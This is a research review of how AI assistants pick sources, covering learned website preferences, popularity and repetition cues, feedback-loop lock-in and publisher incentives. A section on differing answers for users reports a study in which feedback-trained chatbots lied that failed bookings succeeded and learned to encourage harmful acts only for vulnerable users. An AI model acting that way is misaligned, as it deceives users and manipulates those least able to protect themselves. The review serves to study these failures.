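| Scientific papers | arXiv | +16 to +34 |
| Scientific papers | Medium | −26 to −5 |
| Scientific papers | Reddit | −38 to −21 |

The scores for Reddit don't show that models treat it as unreliable in general. A Reddit thread may mention a suitable hotel, but it isn't a hotel listing, and a model could reasonably prefer a page where the user can book a room. The contrast between Booking.com and Expedia is harder to explain this way, because they offer much the same service.

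The preferences were often strong enough to outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where a model chose exactly one of them. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better one came from an avoided source. The figure was 2% when the sources were swapped and 19% when both were neutral.

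These percentages may exaggerate the influence of the source's name because the researchers used the same runs to classify the sources and to count the poor choices. Items that met the same listed requirements could also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their descriptions.

Two further experiments tested the effect of a source's name separately from that of the item itself. When Song and colleagues hid website names and addresses, preferences became weaker but didn't disappear. Restoring them raised the preferred sources' scores by an average of 5.8 points and lowered the avoided sources' scores by 5.9. Most of the change came from the web address alone.

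The researchers then took pairs of equally suitable items and swapped the addresses, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. Every model chose the same item more often when it carried the address of a preferred source. The increase was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for scientific papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, where three of the 12 results were not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the displayed source affects a model's choice, at least when it must choose between two short listings and can't open either page.

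A model's preference for a website may begin as a reasonable generalization. Among the most common websites, those whose items met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78. The preference becomes a problem when the model relies on the site's record even though the item it is considering is worse.

To test whether training could produce this habit, Song and colleagues used DPO to train three smaller models on 5,000 pairs of products. They replaced the real website names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. The winner was always the better product, which the researchers chose without considering the source. But they made three versions of the training data, in which Kelto's name appeared on the better product in 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs.

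They then tested the models on pairs of equally good products, with these results across three sets of invented names:

- After training with an even split, the models chose the target source 49% to 51% of the time.
- When the target source had been on the better product 80% of the time, they chose it 70% to 75% of the time.
- When it had been on the better product 20% of the time, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time.

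Models can develop a preference for a source even when every training judgment is correct and nobody has rated any source. The models could have learned to compare only the products, but the source's name was a useful clue in training, and they kept using it when it no longer helped.

In the earlier example with two sources, ordinary ratings would be a weaker clue. Suppose a developer pairs an approved answer based on one source with a disapproved answer based on the other. If users notice every error, the approved answer is the one based on the accurate source in 71% of such pairs. If they notice one error in ten, the figure is only 53%. Song and colleagues didn't test a split that close to even, so it isn't clear how strong a preference it would create. A feature that users respond to more readily, such as a site's lively writing, could produce a more uneven split and a stronger preference.

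The experiment doesn't show how existing models came to favor Booking.com or arXiv. Companies rarely publish their training data, and a model could also learn about a site's reputation from pretraining text.

### What reduced the preference

Song and colleagues also tried to remove an existing preference. Before training, the three smaller models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equally good pairs. After DPO on data in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, that share fell to between 50% and 52%. When Amazon had the better product only 20% of the time, the models chose it in 18% to 25% of the test pairs, so rebalancing too far creates the opposite preference. This remedy requires developers to know which product or answer is better without relying on its source, and user ratings often can't tell them that.

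Missing information seems to make models rely more on the source. In one example, neither of two listings gave a price, and a model chose Walmart's as more likely to meet the $50 limit. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced how often five models chose the preferred source by between 3 and 28 percentage points. But two of the models still chose it 89% and 94% of the time, down from about 96%.

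Telling the models that a website's address has nothing to do with price made almost no difference. Telling them that the less preferred shop usually has low prices reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. But that instruction replaces one assumption with another that may be false. The developer also has to know in advance which source the models prefer less.

### Different answers for different users

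Ratings can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train models repeatedly on simulated thumbs ratings, with other language models standing in for real users. None of the experiments involved choosing sources.

In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded. Similarly, an assistant's users can't see that a cited page doesn't support the answer until they check it.

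In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most rated responsible advice highly, but a small group, whom the researchers described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

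This would be hard to detect from average results. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change, and none when only 2% of the users were vulnerable. Adding existing safety data didn't help much, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from that data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips.

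The simulated users may have been easier to exploit than real ones, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted behavior, but they don't measure how often that happens in products. Williams and colleagues point out that training with paid raters gives a model less opportunity to learn such behavior, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

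A model could in principle learn to target its citations in the same way. If people who have already praised ashwagandha give better ratings to answers that cite satisfied users, training could make the model cite forums to them and health agencies to everyone else. ChatGPT can already use saved memories about a user to write its search queries. Researchers who test with new accounts wouldn't see the difference, so they would need to ask the same question with several user histories and compare the sources cited.

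## Do language models treat popularity as a sign of authority?

Ratings can also influence an assistant without any further training, if the text it reads includes a phrase like "2,300 upvotes", "4.7 stars" or "best seller". In experiments, most models favor the source or product with the more impressive number or label, sometimes by a wide margin, but they are much worse at judging whether the number is good evidence.

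### Larger audiences win conflicts

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested what models do when two sources contradict each other and nothing else favors either one. The researchers used fictional people, buildings and products, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. In one example, a table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, and an otherwise identical table gives August 14, 1987. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs and tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

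Each model chose between the two answers, first with no sources named and then with a source above each table. The measure is the difference that the sources make:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% with no sources shown, perhaps only because the table with that date comes first. The researchers then attribute the 1986 date to a newspaper with a circulation of 400,000 and the other date to one with a circulation of 2,000. If the probability rises to 70%, the model's preference for the larger newspaper is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the original 55% removes the effect of the table's position, and the researchers also ran every pair in both orders.

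All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and named people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still picked one of the two dates most of the time, although they had no good way to choose.

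Within each type of source, all the models Schuster and colleagues tested tended to side with the more popular one. Some newspapers were given a circulation of 100 to 5,000 and others 25,000 to 600,000. Some social media accounts had fewer than 100 followers and others had between 1,000 and a million. When the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", the preference disappeared, so the models were responding to what the number meant, not just to its size.

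Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to learn whether it favors popular ones. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when the sources conflicted. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) gives an example involving follower counts on X. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favor sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but in practice it gave more weight to sources with more.

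### Repetition can outweigh a better source

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against social media users who agreed with each other. They presented the agreement in three ways and measured how much the models' preferences shifted compared with a single user.

| What the model saw against the government table | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of a table, each from a different user | 33.9 |
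| One table that named two users as its sources | 6.2 |
| Two copies of a table, both from the same user | 30.0 |

A second copy of the text led every model to favor social media over the government, even when both copies came from one account. Adding a second user's name had little effect, although agreement from another person is some evidence that a claim is true and repetition by the same person is not.

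On the web, this could let a forum post copied by several sites outweigh a health agency's page. However, the experiment used word-for-word copies in short tables, and copies on real websites often differ in wording and length. Search software can remove exact duplicates, but Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates is harder with realistic documents, and that it would be wrong to do so without considering where each one came from.

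Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect. In most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. The researchers got further by retraining one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B, with this loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(old model without repetition, new model without repetition) + 0.8 × D(old model without repetition, new model with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the model's existing preferences, and the second trains it to answer as if each table had appeared only once. The training examples used newspapers and named people, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

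The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction came in tests where a government table competed with repeated information that had no source, and the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the government table when nothing was repeated also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. Because the method tries to preserve a model's other preferences, it presumably wouldn't stop the model from favoring accounts with more followers.

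### Star ratings and "best seller" labels

Shopping experiments test more capable models on a more realistic task. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models use a simulated online shop. Each model had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add one product to the cart. Both products were in the same category, with similar ratings and prices. In some trials, the researchers added a line below one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that more than 50,000 customers had bought it. They ran over 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 1,500 of the same choices for comparison.

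The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points. A dagger marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| | Higher rating | Seen first | Added line | Added line, with ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +61.8 | +16.7 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| o4 Mini | +81.2 | +11.1† | +8.5 | +38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +46.7 | −9.2† | +37.2 | +55.9 |
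| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +48.8 | −2.0† | +31.2 | +55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +64.7 | +5.2† | +1.4† | +9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +2.9† | +88.8 | +0.5† | 0.0† |
| People | +5.0† | +4.0† | +9.9 | not tested |

For most models, the rating mattered more than anything else on the page. When ratings were equal, price usually mattered most, and the added line had its largest effect when prices were equal too. GPT-4.1 Nano showed extreme position bias, nearly always buying whichever product came first regardless of rating, price or the added line.

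The figures for the added line are averages across ten different messages, including offers and warnings. A recommendation from the review site Wirecutter had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and then the "best seller" label. The label had a larger effect than the specific claim about 50,000 customers.

Larger gaps in rating didn't produce much stronger preferences. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models respond mainly to which product has the better rating, and much less to the size of the difference. If so, a model could prefer a 4.7-star product over a 4.6-star one almost as strongly as over a 3.7-star one.

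The comparison with people needs some care because the participants weren't spending their own money and 30 is a small sample. A shopper with no other instructions can also reasonably pick the higher-rated product. Still, it is worrying that other factors counted for so little, since research that Cherep and colleagues cite found that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. The models did respond strongly to stated preferences. When the researchers described a user who cared little about other customers' opinions, ratings influenced the models' choices much less and price influenced them somewhat more.

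People respond to popularity differently in different settings. In Li and Aral's experiment, a low helpfulness score reduced trust in an AI answer. But in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), engagement counts on social media posts had no significant effect on how credible people found the news.

Choice rates also have a ceiling. If a model picks the labeled product every time, a more persuasive label can't raise the rate any further. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this by raising the labeled product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. They call the extra cost the label's price-equivalent:

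price-equivalent = the smallest price premium at which the model chooses the labeled product no more than 50% of the time

In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between two headphone listings with the same rating and specifications, one of which had an extra sentence. At equal prices, it always chose the listing with the extra sentence when that sentence described the headphones as a best seller with over 10,000 customers, and almost always when it mentioned a printed serial number. Despite these similar choice rates, the best-seller sentence was more persuasive. GPT-4o stopped choosing the headphones with the serial number once they cost about 2% more than the alternative, but kept choosing the best seller until it cost about 13% more, or $17 on a $130 pair.

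| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

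Vague claims of popularity or scarcity were worth little, while strong sales claims and expert endorsements were worth a lot to some models. The wording and the number changed together, so the jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers may come from the term "best-selling". Endorsements also had to be relevant: on a coffee machine, a recommendation from "audio experts" was worth 1.9% to GPT-4o, and one from "coffee experts" was worth 21.6%.

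A low price-equivalent can reflect a model's sensitivity to price rather than resistance to a label. Claude Sonnet readily chose the expert-recommended headphones at equal prices, but soon switched when they cost more. The results also rest on six pairs of products in each of two categories, and most of the models were fairly old by the time Buecheler and colleagues published the study.

### When is popularity good evidence?

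Following the crowd can be sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people vote independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. If 101 people vote, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Each extra vote in an answer's lead multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, a lead of 20 votes makes the leading answer about 3,300 times as likely to be right as wrong.

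This changes if the voters can see the tally. Someone who sees a lead of two votes has stronger evidence from the tally than from their own judgment, so it makes sense for them to copy it, and the same goes for everyone after them. Take the early voters two at a time. Both are right with a probability of 0.36 and both are wrong with a probability of 0.16. Otherwise they split and the tally stays level. The correct answer therefore takes the decisive two-vote lead with this probability:

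0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69%

Economists call this an informational cascade. Every vote after the first two is a copy, so a lead of 20 or 2,000 votes is no stronger evidence than a lead of two. The odds are 2.25 to 1, instead of the 3,300 to 1 that a lead of 20 independent votes would give. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, found the same limit in a simulation. Accuracy improved as the group grew when judgments were independent, but stayed near 69% with copying, because even a large group then contained only about four independent signals.

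Bought votes carry no information about the answer. Honest, independent votes can also reflect something other than accuracy. People may upvote an ashwagandha thread because it is funny or matches their own experience, and neither makes it a good guide to whether the supplement is safe for the liver.

A model may be given the same text, "2,300 upvotes", for threads with different voting histories. That text usually doesn't show when people voted, whether they had seen the earlier votes, or how many readers didn't vote. A thread with 50 upvotes from 60 readers might therefore look weaker than one with 500 upvotes from a million readers.

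Another of Wu and Xiao's experiments suggests this is a real problem. In a game, models decided whether to share money with a partner after reading how many participants had reported that partner for bad behavior. Their decisions changed with the number of reports, but Wu and Xiao detected no additional effect from whether the population was 40, 200 or 1,000. When the text also gave the percentage of participants who had reported the partner, both model families tested took the population into account. Web pages rarely give that kind of percentage for upvotes.

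Models may also fail to check the numbers they are given. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models compared several sources that disagreed. Adding valid statistics to one source's claim made the models rely on it much more, and adding mathematically impossible statistics had nearly as large an effect.

### Changing the count and nothing else

The most direct test would give an assistant the same forum thread with different upvote counts and see whether its answer changed. No 2026 experiment appears to have tested exactly this with web pages, but some are similar.

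In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol read the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers and chose which ones to read in full. Each listing showed the number of earlier AI agents that had supposedly selected the paper. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and randomly gave half of them a head start of five selections. In a matching group of agents, the other half got the head start, so each paper could be compared with and without it.

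The agents chose the papers 60% of the time with the head start and 14% of the time without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 41 to 50 percentage points. The head start was assigned at random, so the papers' quality can't explain the gap. But the agents were choosing what to read, without a particular question to answer or a need to decide whether a paper was right. A count may matter less when the model has a specific question and one page clearly answers it.

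Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) found weaker effects in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, a study that gave models a specific question for each choice. They asked models to recommend the best of ten papers for a research query. They kept the titles and abstracts the same but swapped details such as citation counts, authors and journals between prestigious and obscure papers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their recommendation in 22% to 27% of cases, compared with 33% to 63% for five small open-weight models. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models used default settings that allow their answers to vary.

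The researchers also inflated a mid-ranking paper's citation count to three to five times the real figure and gave it elite authors and a prestigious venue. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked such papers slightly less often than chance. In a pilot study with three small models, citation counts had less than half as much weight as the prestige of the journal or conference. Jinadu's experiment is therefore better evidence about prestige in general than about popularity.

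A mild instruction to ignore fame and citation counts didn't help the three frontier models, whose recommendations changed slightly more often with it. A stronger instruction to judge only the abstract did help. Across all eight models, it reduced mentions of prestige in the explanations by 24 points but changes in the recommendations by only 13, so prestige can still affect a model's choice after the model stops citing it.

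*What Gets Cited* (2026) also suggests that popularity matters most when the candidate pages are otherwise similar. Over 252,000 trials with six models, the strongest influences on which page a model cited were the page's match to the topic, price, recency and position. Signs of trustworthiness had a smaller effect.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's own AI search tool, found a link between a comment's visibility and whether the tool selected it. The link held up when the researchers tested whether differences in relevance could explain it. But the audit was observational, so it can't show whether the tool's model read the vote counts or the search system had already favored popular comments.

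### Do the findings hold for frontier models?

Recent frontier models respond to popularity, at least in some tasks. The strongest evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, because only the counts differed. Jinadu and colleagues' results suggest that frontier models are less influenced by prestige than small ones. None of these experiments included the most capable models available in December 2026.

It is also unclear how much careful reasoning helps models resist the influence of popularity. Chupilkin used GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, and Jinadu and colleagues turned extended reasoning off. But reasoning does not guarantee resistance, since the reasoning models o3 and o4 Mini were the two most influenced by ratings in the shopping experiments.

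The repetition effect is less certain. Schuster and colleagues tested only open-weight models that were already dated by 2026, and required them to answer immediately with a single letter. A current assistant that can reason about its sources might notice that two pages contain the same text. The study's data and code are public, so other researchers could test newer models on the same conflicts.

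## Can feedback loops entrench poor sources?

When an assistant favors sources with good ratings, those sources get more chances than others to earn further good ratings. This feedback loop could cause lock-in, where early luck keeps a source on top even though a better one is available. It could also cause source-quality collapse, where the sources an assistant relies on become less accurate over time.

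Lock-in and a collapse in source quality can occur separately. If an assistant cites the same mediocre website for ten years, it is locked in, but its sources aren't getting worse. Source quality could also collapse for an assistant that constantly switches between websites, if all of them began publishing careless articles.

Experiments with people support a mild form of lock-in. The case for collapse rests on theory and simulations.

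### Two sources and one early approval

Suppose an assistant has two sources on ashwagandha, a health agency and a forum, and cites one of them in each answer. Both start with a score of 0. A thumbs-up adds a point to the cited source and a thumbs-down subtracts one. The assistant always cites the source with the higher score and picks one at random when they are tied. Users approve of 80% of answers, whichever source the assistant cites.

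If the coin picks the forum and the user approves, the forum leads 1 to 0. The agency can't earn ratings until the forum's score falls back to 0. The chance that this ever happens is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, a standard result for random walks. So there is a 75% chance that one approval shuts the agency out for good. If the system ignored dislikes, one approval would always shut the agency out.

A better-liked source has an advantage under this rule, but it can still lose. Suppose users approve of 80% of answers based on the agency and 60% of those based on the forum. From a tie, the agency takes the lead 60% of the time and then has a 75% chance of keeping it forever. The forum takes the lead 40% of the time and has a 33% chance of keeping it. Otherwise the scores become level again and the contest restarts. The agency's chance of winning in the end is therefore:

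(0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.33) = 77%

The forum ends up with every citation in the other 23% of cases, although users like it less.

Ranking sources by their approval rates doesn't solve this. Suppose the assistant tries each source once and then always cites the one with the higher rate. There is a 12% chance that the agency's first answer gets a thumbs-down and the forum's gets a thumbs-up. The assistant then never cites the agency again, because the agency's rate stays at 0% and the forum's can never fall that low.

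A less extreme rule cites each source in proportion to its past approvals. If both sources start with one approval, each has a 50% chance of the first citation. If the forum gets the next approval, it has two of the three, and its chance of a citation rises to 67%. When users like both sources equally, this works like a Pólya urn, a model from probability theory in which an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats.

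The forum's share of citations eventually settles at a value between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. There is a 50% chance that one source ends up with more than three-quarters of the citations and a 20% chance that one ends up with more than nine-tenths, and nothing about the sources explains which one it is.

Luck matters less if the sources start with a longer record. If each starts with ten approvals, the forum's final share would be between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. Lock-in is therefore a bigger risk for new websites and rare questions, where a few ratings make up most of the evidence.

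If users like one source more, its share moves toward 100%. Leaving luck aside, and with one approval each at the start, the totals follow this relationship:

forum's approvals = (agency's approvals)^(*a*/*b*)

Here *a* is the forum's approval rate and *b* is the agency's. If users approve of 80% of the forum's answers and 60% of the agency's, the forum will have about 10,000 approvals by the time the agency has 1,000. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so the forum comes to dominate even if it is wrong more often.

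This can take a very long time when the approval rates are close. In the earlier example of a lively but error-prone forum, the forum's rate was 80.5% and the agency's was 79.6%. By the time the agency had a million approvals, the forum would have about 1.17 million, or 54% of the total. Early luck would matter much more than the small difference in appeal. But a system that measured both rates precisely and always cited the source with the higher rate would cite only the forum.

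Real assistants should be less prone to lock-in than these models because they usually cite several sources and consider relevance. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT also varies its citations when someone repeats a question, so a page left out of one answer may be cited in the next. A loop can also entrench a good source. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the cleanest source came to dominate because the feedback was accurate.

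### What people do when they can see the count

To show that luck caused a success, researchers need to run the same history more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with a music website in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

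Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight separate "worlds". In each world, every song started with zero downloads, and participants saw only that world's counts.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who couldn't see the counts. Success was also less predictable, since a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by number of downloads instead of scattering them in a grid. Position bias may explain some of the increase, because the popular songs were now at the top.

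Quality, which the researchers measured by how often people downloaded a song when they couldn't see the counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, displayed counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not all.

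The song experiments show that early popularity can become entrenched, but they may underestimate how much it could help an inaccurate source. Listeners can tell at once whether a song is unpleasant, which probably limited how well bad songs could do. Someone who reads that a supplement is safe can't detect an error so easily.

A single vote can have a lasting effect. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site that is similar to Reddit, according to MIT News. The researchers gave some new comments an upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone.

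In one study, the first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely than usual to upvote it, and these comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average. Users didn't correct the false upvotes by voting the comments down, according to a passage from the study quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about voting systems. Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects canceled out.

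The planted votes drew more attention to the comments, which could have changed who voted. In a summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) writes that the team found little evidence of this but did find that people's opinions changed.

The effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or lighthearted stories. MIT News quotes Watts, a researcher on the music experiment, asking whether the bias toward positive votes was specific to this site.

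A 25% increase is much milder than the lock-in a Pólya urn can produce, but it came from a single vote. If an assistant finds forum threads through a vote-based ranking, a lucky first vote could slightly improve a thread's chances of reaching the model. The vote count could then influence the model directly, as the false head start did in Chupilkin's experiment.

### Does repeated training narrow what people see?

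Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a recommender system learns from choices that it has already influenced. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived in every round. In each round, every user chose the item with the highest value of:

(rank in the list)^(−0.8) × how much the user expects to enjoy it

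An item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the one in first place. This builds in position bias, and the recommender then uses the resulting choices as evidence of what users like.

In one study, researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that listed items at random and an ideal one that knew exactly what each user would enjoy. When they trained the recommenders only once, users with similar tastes chose more of the same items, but only briefly. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, users' choices kept growing more alike, beyond what the ideal recommender produced, and users were no better off. Recommending the most popular items increased similarity the most across the whole community. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of users with similar tastes.

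These results suggest that frequent retraining can reduce the variety of what a system selects. They don't show that the selected items get worse, because the items never change and the simulation measures enjoyment, not accuracy. Chaney and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence. With repeated training, this could increase variety and make users better off.

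Evidence from real web traffic points against the vicious circle that researchers feared search engines would create in the early 2000s, in which pages with many links ranked higher, so more people found them and linked to them. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) calculated how strong this effect should be. A page with ten times as many links as another would get about ten times as many visits if people found pages only by following links at random, and about 60 times as many if they found pages only through search.

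The researchers then collected data on links and visits for 28,164 websites. Heavily linked sites did get more visits, but their advantage was smaller than either calculation had predicted.

The researchers' explanation is that a search engine chooses only from pages that match the query, and for a narrow query these may not include the most popular pages on the web. When they added realistic queries to their model, it closely reproduced the observed traffic. A small site about drug interactions can therefore come first for a question about ashwagandha and a particular drug, even though it would rank below a big health site for "ashwagandha" alone.

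The same thing could protect specialist sources in AI search, especially when an assistant rewrites one question into several narrow queries. But the study is old, and it measured overall traffic at one time instead of following a loop as it developed. Assistants could also weaken the protection because their answers often cite only a few pages, which leaves less room for small sites than a list of ten results. In Song and colleagues' experiments, models also favored certain web addresses even when the items were equally good, which would give a well-known site an advantage across many queries.

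### How publishers respond to what the system rewards

Lock-in by itself wouldn't make sources less accurate over time. If luck alone decides which source wins, the winner will be about as accurate as the average source. For average accuracy to fall, the system has to favor less accurate sources, or the available sources have to get worse, which can happen when publishers change what they write to suit the ranking.

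Suppose a publisher can spend $500 checking an article's facts, which would raise approval of answers that cite it by two percentage points, or $50 making it livelier, which would raise approval by five points. Spending on style would gain 25 times as much approval per dollar. These figures are invented, though the two-point gain matches the earlier example in which users notice only one error in ten.

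Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyze a similar choice with game theory. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality, which readers like, and how much to use "gaming" tricks such as clickbait, which readers dislike but which attract engagement. One version of their model uses these formulas:

engagement = quality + gaming

reader's benefit = 1 + quality − gaming

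creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

The number γ is between 0 and 1, so gaming takes less effort than quality. The platform shows the reader the item with the most engagement, as long as the reader's benefit isn't below zero, and that item's creator earns 1.

A plain article, with no investment in quality and no gaming, gives the reader a benefit of 1. A rival can beat it by adding one unit of gaming, which raises engagement to 1 and lowers the reader's benefit to 0. Any more gaming alone would drive the reader away, so the next rival must also add quality. With 0.5 units of quality and 1.5 of gaming, engagement reaches 2 and the reader's benefit is still 0. Competition has raised quality, but the reader is worse off than with the plain article.

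This leads to several results, some of them surprising:

- When readers all tolerate gaming equally, articles with more gaming also have at least as much quality.
- Under the same condition, making gaming more expensive lowers the average quality of what people read. A creator will spend at most 1 in total, which buys up to 0.82 units of quality if γ is 0.1 but only 0.33 if γ is 0.5.
- Readers in the example would do better if the platform picked articles at random, because creators would have no reason to add gaming.
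- When readers differ widely in their tolerance, ranking by engagement can produce much lower quality than ranking by quality itself. It can even produce less engagement.

In the model, readers must get some benefit, which forces creators to keep investing in quality, so quality doesn't always collapse. But Immorlica and colleagues assume that readers can judge quality perfectly before they decide whether to read. If people can't tell whether a health claim is accurate, they won't leave when it is wrong, and publishers have less reason to invest in accuracy. Applied to AI answers, the model suggests that hidden errors are a greater danger than obvious clickbait, though the researchers didn't analyze that case.

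Publishers' incentives also depend on what they gain from being cited. People rarely click the sources in an AI answer, so a news site funded by advertising may gain little from being accurate or popular. A company that sells a product benefits when an assistant recommends it, even if nobody visits the company's website. Assistants could therefore increase the share of the web produced by publishers with something to sell, although this is an inference.

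The choice of feedback signal affects what publishers have to compete on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two signals on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking, which predicted behavior such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet, would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, and asked which tweets the person wanted to see.

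Twitter's ranking selected tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to political opponents than the most recent tweets. Users valued the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more overall, and they valued the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. So the ranking favored political content that people engaged with but didn't want to see.

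The researchers then built a new top ten for each person from the tweets that person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore correct some problems with engagement but still favor content that agrees with them.

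Clicks and time on a page resemble Twitter's signals, while a thumbs-up is closer to the survey answers. An assistant that learned from thumbs might favor less sensational sources than one that learned from clicks, but the Twitter study doesn't show that those sources would be more accurate. It also compared tweets at a single point in time, so it couldn't measure whether the ranking changed how writers behaved.

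### When machine-written text fills the results

Language models have made it much cheaper to publish articles, so the pool of sources is changing quickly. Some search systems also seem to favor machine-written text. In 2024 research, retrievers built on neural networks often ranked a passage written by a language model above a human-written passage with nearly the same meaning. Researchers call this "source bias," although "source" here means whether a person or a model wrote the text, not which website published it.

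*Perplexity Trap* (2025) linked the bias to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's wording is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to use predictable words, and according to the paper, retrievers wrongly score predictable text as more relevant.

More recent tests point to training as the cause instead. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that perplexity didn't adequately explain the results. Retrievers consistently came to prefer machine-written text after training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries and passages. Training on another dataset, NQ320K, made them favor human writing, and a third, SciFact, had no consistent effect.

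*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in which human passages had machine-written counterparts. It also took retrievers that had never learned from relevance labels, trained them on MS MARCO, and found that the labels can create a preference for machine-written text. As in Song and colleagues' experiment with invented shop names, training a system to pick better items also taught it an unintended preference. The two 2026 studies suggest that developers could reduce the bias by changing the training data, and that some assistants may not have it.

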